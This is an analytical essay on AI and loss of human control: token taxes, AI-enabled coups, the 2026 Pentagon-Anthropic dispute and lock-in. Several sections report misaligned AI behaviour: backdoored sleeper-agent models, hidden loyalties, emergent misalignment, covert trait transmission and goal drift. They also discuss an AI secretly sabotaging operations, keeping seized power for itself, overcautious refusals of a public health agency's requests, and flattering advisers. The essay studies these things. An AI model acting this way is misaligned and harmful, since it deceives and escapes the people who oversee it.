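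The comparison suggests that resource wealth tends to reinforce the institutions already in place, but the order of events isn't the only thing that matters. In other countries, good institutions have developed alongside resource wealth or decayed later. Botswana became independent in 1966 and found diamonds the following year, when its democratic institutions were very new. It has held regular elections ever since, and the party that had governed from the start gave up power peacefully after losing in 2024. Venezuela became a democracy in 1958, decades after its oil boom began, and remained one for about forty years before its leaders dismantled most of the checks on their power.

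Today's democracies would receive AI wealth as Norway received oil wealth, with their institutions already in place. This is a real reason for hope, but AI differs from oil in two ways. Norway's government still needs Norwegians because oil brought in money, but people continued to teach, nurse, police and pay most of the ordinary taxes. AI could supply the revenue and do the work as well. Unlike oil, AI can also draft laws and advise ministers, so it could change the institutions that are supposed to decide how to use the wealth.

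### Taxing tokens

Irwin and colleagues propose to replace lost revenue with a tax on tokens, the pieces of words in which language models read and write. They use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise, as a share of the whole economy:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and owners of capital receive 40 per cent of income, labour taxes can raise at most about 46 per cent of GDP. If they receive 90 per cent, the limit is below 10 per cent.

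A token tax would add a percentage to the price of using a model. At a rate of 10 per cent, a company that charges a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, so countries without AI companies would also benefit. It would apply only to final consumers, because taxing every purchase between businesses would discourage investment.

A token tax would be difficult to collect because companies could report fewer tokens than they used. Irwin and colleagues want the firms that supply the computing power to check the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an approach borrowed from Norway's rules against tax avoidance. As a last resort, auditors would examine how the model produced its output. Researchers have not yet solved the technical problems with the first two checks, so for now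 the tax would depend on audits, the most intrusive of the three. Businesses that run freely available models on their own machines could still escape the tax. The US government might also retaliate against the tax, as it threatened to do over European taxes on digital services.

Even a perfectly collected token tax would solve only part of the problem. It could pay for schools and basic incomes, which would help prevent absolute disempowerment. But a government funded by the tax might need its citizens as little as rich oil states need theirs. The exemption for businesses helps somewhat, because the revenue would then depend on people being able to buy AI services. If people's only income were a state grant, however, the treasury would partly be taxing its own payments. Norway's example suggests that who controls the money matters more than what is taxed. Irwin and colleagues want governments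 to pass the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens.

### Would AI warn people?

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that everyone losing influence in this way is unlikely if AI systems are truthful and serve their users. It argues that superhuman advisers would tell leaders where their choices were heading, and that the leaders of a few states and companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Its guess is that all people losing influence despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

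One reply is that a warning doesn't help people who can't act on it alone. Every fishing crew on a lake may know that the fish are running out, but a crew that stays home only leaves more for the others. AI advisers could help the crews negotiate and enforce a limit, which weakens this reply more for a few governments than for millions of companies and households.

People may also prefer advisers that don't warn them. The same critique tries to construct the strongest opposing case, with about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models for customers. Many customers choose systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. Some buy truthful systems, but others dismiss their warnings as attacks on their way of life, and cautious people lose ground because they use AI less. The systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. According to the critique,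 this probably wouldn't last, because people would also put millions of AI systems to work on improving alignment. That seems plausible if customers want better alignment, but in this scenario many don't.

The critique also suggests waiting, since a gradual problem would give people time to understand it and respond. Waiting works when the early stages of a problem hurt, but in the model with rising wages, the early stages are pleasant and people have less leverage by the time they end.

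### Owners, voters and old rights

Legal power might protect people after their labour has lost its value. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own them. If they did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal on the legal liability of AI agents, argues that people will also keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

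The argument about ownership is persuasive for people who own a lot. Most people own little besides a home and perhaps a pension, so if the argument holds, rule by a small group is likelier than a general loss of human influence. Ownership may also protect wealth better than power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost influence to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position.

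Votes are spread much more evenly than shares, and rights have often outlasted the bargaining power that helped to win them. In 1971, while it was drafting young men for the war in Vietnam, the United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18. Campaigners had argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended in 1973, but 18-year-olds kept the vote. Pensioners are an even better example. They have no work to withhold, but politicians in many democracies compete for their support because they vote in large numbers.

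These cases are strong evidence that rights can outlast the original reason for them, but weaker evidence about a state that no longer needs anyone. Young Americans still worked and paid taxes after the draft ended in 1973, and workers have reason to protect pensioners because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Rights also depend on people who enforce them, such as judges who rule against the government and officers who refuse to close a polling station. If software did those jobs, the security of the vote would depend on the software's instructions.

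### When people would rather delegate

People may have good reasons to hand decisions over. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* compares human government in a world of well-aligned superhuman AI to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions, and argues that refusing to delegate could be a grave mistake. If an AI could halve deaths in hospitals, keeping human managers in charge would mean twice as many deaths. *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also accepts that some futures of this kind could look like a utopia, and is very uncertain how likely the bad ones are.

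The critics are right that a fall in human involvement need not be a loss, though Kulveit and colleagues often write as if it always were. A passenger with a willing chauffeur, for example, still chooses the destination. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

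Those options can shrink while the service improves. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Christiano expected that people would eventually be unable to reverse such changes, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would oppose it. So preferring to delegate today is a good reason to do so, but not to give up the ability to reverse that decision later.

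### Telling drift from delegation

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring several things, including AI's share of GDP, how much AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. These figures would show how far AI had spread, but most of them would also rise under ordinary delegation.

A minister can test for lost control by occasionally refusing the system's advice, and elections offer a similar test for a whole state. Researchers could collect every case over ten years in which voters elected a government that had promised to reverse a policy. They could then compare ministries that rely heavily on AI with similar ones that don't, and record how often the policy changed, how long it took and whether people's lives changed with it. Similar results in both groups would point to delegation, while reversals that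 were rarer, slower or limited to the wording of the law in the AI-reliant ministries would point to drift.

This test could miss AI gradually changing what people want, since voters who had absorbed the systems' advice would see nothing they wanted to reverse. Researchers could look for this by giving a random group of volunteers a different adviser, or none, for several months and comparing their political views with those of the rest. A difference would show that the advice had influenced people but not whether the influence was harmful, because good advice also changes minds.

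Unemployment figures would probably give a late warning. *Meeting the Coming Wave* points out that workers lose economic power when an algorithm monitors them or an employer prices their output against an automated alternative, well before anyone claims unemployment benefits. An earlier sign would be strikes becoming less disruptive. If a week-long walkout once stopped nine-tenths of a port's traffic and now stops a tenth, the dockers have lost most of their leverage, even if they all still have jobs and earn more than before.

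## Control by whom: governments, companies and small groups

Suppose a dictator has replaced his soldiers, police and tax collectors with machines that carry out every order he gives. He is human and firmly in control, so a promise that humans will stay in control of AI doesn't rule out his regime.

### Some person, the government or the public

An individual or small group, a legitimate government, or the public may control a governing system. An individual or small group controls it if they can direct it. A legitimate government controls it if the system obeys whoever lawfully holds office, and only within the powers of that office. The public controls it if citizens can find out what the system does and change it through elections, parliament and the courts.

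If the president of a republic with an automated army orders it to the border and it goes, the president controls it, but we can't yet tell whether it obeys the office or the person. We would find out if the president lost an election, refused to leave and ordered the army to surround parliament. If the army obeyed, it would be under one person's control rather than the legitimate government's. If it refused, and took orders from the winner from the day of the handover, the government would control it. An automated civil service needs a similar test, such as whether its tax software stops auditing the opposition's donors once a court forbids it.

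Suppose the army and the civil service both pass, and the new president's majority then classifies what the state's surveillance software collects. Every order the software receives is lawful, so the legitimate government is in control. But the public is not in control, because voters can't object to data collection they don't know about.

A company could also hold control. If the army's supplier had kept a secret way to command it, the supplier's chief executive would be in charge instead of the president or the voters, though humans would still be in control.

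### The power to refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Rulers who wanted to break the law have always needed many people to help them, and those people could refuse. If AI could do their work, that check would be lost. This loss differs from the slow decline in citizens' bargaining power because a refusal can decide a government's fate in one night.

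On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers climbed the fences and voted to end martial law within about three hours. The commander of the special forces later testified that he had been ordered to drag them out and had not done so. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office, credited the vote to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their duties passively. The vote could go ahead without a mutiny because enough people were slow to carry out their orders.

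An invented example shows why it matters that there are many such people. Suppose an illegal order needs the cooperation of 50 officers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 cooperate is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If 50 copies of one AI model with the same 5 per cent chance of refusing held those posts, they would probably all decide alike, so the order would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Using five different models for ten posts each would only lower this to 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent.

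Real officers watch one another rather than deciding independently, and a coup often succeeds because everyone expects it to. The 5 per cent figure could also be different for a machine. If engineers trained the model to refuse illegal orders 99 times out of 100, one model would stop more coups than the 50 officers. Automation therefore needn't abolish refusal, but it moves the decision from many officers to the few people who train the model.

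Soldiers' freedom to disobey has also brought down lawful governments. In 1973 Chile's armed forces overthrew an elected president, Salvador Allende. Machines that obeyed only the lawful government would not have joined the coup. An army of such machines would protect a government from its generals, but the public would still need protection from the government.

### Loyal systems, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

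Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make coups easier. In one, leaders replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them. This could happen through requests that seem routine. A president might ask for an army that follows the commander-in-chief, which sounds like the ordinary chain of command. A ministry might have its agents take instructions from the minister's account because that is the simplest way to set them up. But human officials also answer to the law, and can go to prison for following an illegal order. Unless somebody builds an equivalent constraint into the agents, they will answer only to the minister, which gives the minister a power that earlier ministers didn't have.

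Hidden loyalties are harder to find. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could build military systems that pass every security test but serve their makers once the army deploys them. In 2024 researchers led by a team at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Davidson and colleagues also worry that such a loyalty could spread as AI systems help build their successors. An army might then buy a compromised system from a company whose current staff were all honest.

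The remaining danger is that a few senior people in a company or a government might be the only ones who can use the best systems for planning, persuasion, weapons design or hacking. Their institution could look normal from outside. A parliamentary committee that relied on last year's model to examine the work of this year's would have trouble discovering what those people were doing.

Davidson and colleagues want AI companies to write and enforce rules against such misuse, have their systems audited for hidden loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing is the most awkward of these proposals, because giving more people a system that can break into a ministry's computers is also dangerous.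 Giving access to a legislature's auditors would let them check the insiders without giving everyone the ability to attack.

Using several suppliers would help most against a hidden loyalty, because a plotter inside one company would control only part of the army. It would help less against a president who could order every supplier to install the same instructions.

Anyone plotting a coup would still have rivals with AI, including other companies, other states, regional governments and the opposition. A group whose system is only slightly better can't ignore them. How far this protects a country depends on the size of the lead and on who controls the weapons, since a newspaper with an excellent AI model can expose a coup but can't stop the soldiers carrying it out.

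Armies also adopt technology slowly, and most soldiers are still human. Davidson and colleagues reply that a coup doesn't need a whole army, since some have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. That is true, but those coups depended on the other forces deciding to stay out. Human soldiers might be less willing to stand aside for one person with drones than for fellow soldiers. For now, this makes an AI-enabled coup in a large democracy look unlikely, and it gives such countries time to adopt safeguards before they automate the units that guard the capital.

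A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, and can't easily have people oversee it at the same time. If the AI has aims of its own, it may keep the power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter, but a reckless one could leave no human in control of the country.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense has been in dispute with Anthropic for much of 2026 over who may limit the military's use of AI. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. Anthropic eventually allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary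 Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military was using Claude.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

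The government objected to a company setting the limits at all. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should make those decisions, not "unelected tech executives". *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, argues the point more calmly. It accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it.

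Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote of a more specific fear, that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to either limit. If Michael's account is right, the offer of exceptions made the terms more flexible, but it also gave a company executive a say in particular operations, which an outright ban would not have done.

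The distrust grew further when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) connects this with media reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to this use of Claude.

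Hegseth has a good point about legitimate government, since voters elected the president and not Amodei. But "all lawful uses" limits the military only where a law covers the use and somebody enforces it. If Congress has never considered what AI can learn by combining millions of people's records, the phrase lets the executive, rather than the public, decide whether to combine them. Anthropic's limits don't give the public control either, because a company wrote them and could drop them. Congress could settle both questions by passing a law.

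### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on 26 February 2026. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. He relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains.

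On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The statute at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that the Pentagon tests each new model before deploying it, and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

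Lin also concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, "we are very close here", which is hard to reconcile with suspecting sabotage. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose whatever supplier it liked, but not that it could impose such broad penalties on one it had rejected.

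On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, and the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's noble intentions. Anthropic had told the court that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber".

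The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. The passage printed in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon still gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and acted against it only when it refused the new term.

The two courts disagree more about the government's motives than about the technology. Anthropic could have no control over the Pentagon's current model and still influence next year's. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under her narrower statute, according to Bot Mutiny.

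Every supplier has this kind of influence because every supplier trains its models. Anthropic stood out because it had openly refused a term. A government that trained its own models would give the same influence to its own engineers. The influence can also be unintentional. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. According to Lawfare, the government's lawyers feared something worse: undisclosed guardrails in the models. Such guardrails would be a mild form of hidden loyalty. Testing can reveal some of them, but a supplier's promise can't rule them out.

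Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She noted that the statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it covers subversion by deceit, not limits that a contractor states openly. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described other threats.

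On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation that the appeals judges upheld remains in force until the court acts.

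Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI by June (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). In September it expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). For the government, this is evidence of control, since it could replace a supplier within about eight months of the quarrel. But it also shows how little one company's refusal achieves when others will take the work. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns. In South Korea, by contrast, the officers' reluctance mattered because Yoon had no other army to replace them.

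### Obedience and refusal

If companies can't reliably refuse on the public's behalf, AI systems might be able to. Engineers could train an army's systems to reject an order to fire on a parliament, whoever gives it. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, and it would work even if every company were willing to supply the army.

Letting an AI system refuse illegal orders would also make the army harder to control. The system can mistake a legal order for an illegal one, perhaps in the middle of an air raid. An enemy could try to cause such mistakes with forged evidence, such as a false report that a barracks is a hospital. When one soldier wrongly refuses, another can usually take over, but copies of one model might all refuse at once.

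How an AI system refuses matters. One that only declined to take part, and said so openly, would leave people free to correct it or use something else, just as a commander can replace a soldier who lowers his rifle. One that secretly sabotaged the operation would be deciding for them, like a soldier who arrests his commander and so takes power himself. But open refusal protects the public only if the ruler has no replacement for the system. A ruler with other machines or loyal troops could switch it off and use them instead.

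Someone also has to decide what the system refuses to do. If its maker decides, a company has the veto that Hegseth objected to. If the president decides, the system will never refuse the president. A legislature has the best claim to decide, and courts could interpret its rules. A refusal would then take control away from the person giving the order and keep it with the legitimate government. But the president's party may control the legislature and could repeal the rule just before it was needed. Making the rule harder to repeal would protect it from that majority, but would also stop a later majority from correcting a rule that turned out to be wrong.

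## Lock-in: when control can no longer be regained

A feature of the world, such as an institution's goals, is locked in if it is very likely to last for an extremely long time. For example, a rule against firing on parliament would be locked in if nobody could ever repeal it. Lock-in has hardly been a practical problem so far, because nobody has known how to keep an institution unchanged for even a few thousand years.

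In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI of roughly human ability could change this, because it would allow people to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it.

### Path dependence, choice and lock-in

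Path dependence means that where a system ends up depends on what happened early in its history. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) traces the idea to Brian Arthur, who showed that early chance events can determine a system's course, and to Douglass North, who argued that inefficient institutions survive because replacing them costs too much. Swedes drove on the left until 1967, when their government moved the country to the right overnight. The switch was expensive, and most voters had rejected it in a referendum twelve years earlier, but it worked. In ordinary path dependence, people can still change course if they accept the expense.

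The philosopher Toby Ord defines lock-in as key aspects of civilisation's future being "almost impossible to change". This would exclude laws against murder, which have lasted because people keep choosing them, though any parliament could repeal its own tomorrow. Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in by prediction. A feature becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run future was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards.

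They avoid Ord's wording because it is often hard to say who is able to make a change. Suppose a regime staffs its government with AI officials designed to love its constitution. The officials could amend it at any time, but none of them ever wants to. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill treats rulers who could change things but never will as a central case of lock-in. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and strong path dependence.

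The definition based on prediction has a drawback, which Finnveden and colleagues admit. It classes a society that rashly fixed its first guess with one that thought for centuries, settled on a view and would still listen to a new argument. Anyone asking about control needs to tell these societies apart. It helps to ask whether an attempt at change would succeed, and whether somebody has made sure that nobody will ever try. The murder law is not locked in by either test, but the AI officials' constitution is locked in by the second.

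### One highest decision-maker

Worldwide lock-in is easiest to imagine if nobody outside can interfere. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and control major features of its territory, including taxes and who gets which land. The United Nations is not a singleton because it can't tax anyone or overrule its strongest members. A superpower isn't one either while it has rivals that could threaten it.

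A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. It might leave people to run their own lives and do little except prevent wars. Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually, and he sees advantages in one, such as an end to arms races.

The main danger of a bad singleton is that there is no one outside it to help. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to a better-run country. None of this can happen if there is only one government. Still, a singleton need not be locked in. A democratic world republic could change its goals at every election, and its citizens would have lost only the help of outsiders.

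### The argument in three steps

Finnveden and colleagues argue that an institution could store its goals without loss, that AI could carry them out faithfully, and that a dominant institution could stop anyone or anything from disrupting it.

Part of the storage problem is that a text can't record its writers' views on every question. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma that a new technology has created. An AI that had spent years learning what an institution's founders wanted could answer such questions, and the institution could store the AI as a file.

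Files get damaged, so the institution would keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose it keeps three, and each has an independent chance of 0.001 of becoming corrupted in a given year. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies go bad:

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single copy. Even with repairs every year, the institution should expect about three failures over a million years. With five copies, the chance of any failure in that time falls to about 1 per cent, and with seven to roughly 1 in 29,000. Extra copies take few resources, so this part of the argument is strong.

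The calculation for three copies assumes that they fail independently. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a single event, such as an attack by someone with access to all the copies, corrupts every one, the true risk is more than thirty times the calculated risk. Adding copies of the same kind won't reduce the risk from such an event. Spreading them across continents protects against fires and earthquakes but not against a flaw in the original.

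The institution also needs staff who will act on the stored goals. Human officials have their own ambitions, whereas engineers could test an AI in thousands of simulated crises before giving it a job. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to align AI reliably, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because the AI need not be much cleverer than people and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods.

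An AI that learns on the job may gradually change its aims. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a regime could save a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. For a difficult decision, it could start several copies of the original, give each a different summary of the facts and have them debate. It could also require an AI engineer that has worked on a design for months to get approval from a copy that has spent much less time on it. If the regime still feared that its AIs' aims would change, it could ban philosophy, or stop technological progress altogether so that no new questions arose.

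Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. It could then spread its computers and supplies so widely that only a global catastrophe would destroy them all, and it could watch everybody. The researchers estimate that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, or seven times the world's average output per person. A hundredfold fall in price would reduce this to about 7 per cent of that output, and they cite past falls by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. They doubt that a regime would need to watch everybody this closely, since it might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival power or leaving for space.

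Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storage and defence are solid, but are less sure that AI would stay faithful. They know of no convincing objection to total stability, but can't show that they have found every possible source of drift.

### Why earlier regimes fell

Rulers have often wanted their rule to last forever, but have failed. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AI could remove each of the usual causes of this failure.

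Foreign intervention ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in other countries were visibly richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat, because there would be no other countries.

Ageing and death force every ruler to hand over power, and the successor may have other ideas. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg found that without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled for only four more years. Most dictators apparently fall before they grow old, so immortality alone would not keep them in office. It would matter much more to a regime that had already defeated its enemies.

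Social and technological change can alter what people value. Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues reply that such shocks will end when there is nothing important left to invent, and that a dominant institution would be too far ahead for any new technology to let a weak group overtake it. The second reply doesn't quite fit the printing press, because Protestantism succeeded partly because some German princes converted, not because Protestants overpowered them all. An institution would be safe from this kind of change only if its AI officials could not be converted.

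When rebellions succeed, it is usually because soldiers or police join in or stand aside. Replacing them with loyal machines would remove that possibility, whether the machines served a government or someone planning a coup.

A regime would have to deal with all these causes, because any one of them is enough to end it.

### What a million years would take

If an institution has the same risk of collapse, *r*, every year, its chance of lasting a million years is (1 − *r*)^1,000,000. For an even chance,

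*r* ≈ ln 2 / 1,000,000 ≈ 0.0000007

or about 7 in 10 million. This has to cover everything that could end the institution, including asteroids, hackers, hidden software faults and a change of heart among its officials. An institution that only needs an even chance of lasting 250 years can afford a risk 4,000 times as high.

Natural disasters seem less likely to end an AI civilisation than a human one. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that they have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently ending civilisation this century. That is roughly 1 in a million per year, which with no other risks would leave a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that the estimate applies to people. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks out the sun and kills crops,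 and an AI civilisation running on nuclear power wouldn't need crops. The institution would still have to feed its people to continue governing them.

No track record could confirm such a low risk. To be 95 per cent sure that the risk was below 7 in 10 million a year, researchers would need to observe over four million years of operation without a collapse, for example in a thousand separate institutions for more than 4,000 years each. Simulations could supply some of this experience, but only of situations that somebody thought to simulate. So the claim that a particular institution would probably last a million years is extremely strong and has to rest almost entirely on theory.

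But the figure describes how reliable the institution must be, not how sure anyone must be that it can be built. Someone who thinks there is only a one in five chance that engineers could ever build one this reliable still has good reason to worry about who might use it.

The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. That is roughly right for companies, since *The mortality of companies* cites research in which their lifespans generally fit the pattern that a constant risk would produce. For states, the risk may grow with age. The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Will World Government Rot?* that software, legal systems and empires all become more tangled and harder to change as they age, and he points to a 2023 study in which ancient states became more vulnerable over time. If a world government aged in the same way, it would be even less likely to last a million years.

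### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill expects the risk to move in the other direction. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for the next twenty, then for forty, and so on. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity".

A hypothetical example shows how much a falling risk of failure helps a government last. Suppose the first period is ten years, each later period is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each. Seventeen periods cover about 1.3 million years, and the chance of surviving them all is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17 per cent. If the chance of failure instead starts at 10 per cent and halves each period, the chance of surviving levels off at about 81 per cent. To hold power for a million years, the founders would therefore only have to build an institution that lasts ten years and keeps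 getting better at surviving.

MacAskill describes several ways a government might lock itself in. It could have an AI enforce a constitution, and reload the original version to check that later versions were still loyal. He compares this to a Supreme Court that could question James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of guessing what they meant. Rulers might also live indefinitely. They could choose the values of the next generation of AI systems, and perhaps of children. Such a dictatorship might need no secret police because its subjects would sincerely approve of it.

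MacAskill thinks events in the lifetime of people now alive are fairly likely to have effects this persistent. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he gives a more than one in three chance that an explosion in AI capability begins within ten years. He cites a long list of purges to support the claim that rulers would use the opportunity to entrench themselves. The list is good evidence that rulers want to do this but weaker evidence that they can. Pope Innocent III's crusade helped to permanently wipe out the Cathars, a Christian sect, but the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot are all gone.

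### Whether an AI's values would stay fixed

Hanson doubts that AI would make values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can also last indefinitely, but its owners keep altering it until it becomes unusable. To keep an AI's values fixed while it learned, engineers would probably have to separate those values from the rest of its thinking, which he doubts they can do.

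Experiments on current models support him. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained models only to write insecure code. Some then produced statements that humans should be enslaved. Such changes can also pass unnoticed from one model to another. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write lists of numbers and removed any with sinister associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining numbers could still make another model misaligned.

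Both results involve further training, but models can also drift without it, so never retraining its original model might not protect a regime from drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put AI agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profits, while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. The newer models, all from 2025, kept to the goal almost perfectly for 30 rounds. But when they took over from an older model that had already given in to the pressure, several of them continued its drift. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently in all the tests of this kind.

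This complicates a regime that relies on fresh copies, because a newly started official has to read files that record what earlier officials did. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having several copies read different summaries and compare their conclusions. That should catch drift that varies from copy to copy, as much of it did in the experiment. But it won't catch an error that every copy makes, for the same reason that a majority vote can't correct a flaw in the original file.

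The models in these experiments are far from the carefully tested systems that Finnveden and colleagues have in mind. The results show that digital storage alone doesn't make values stable, but they don't rule out engineers eventually producing stable values.

### The same words, read differently

Storing a text perfectly doesn't settle what it means. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) asked five AI models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from one of Anthropic's constitutions for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85 per cent of them.

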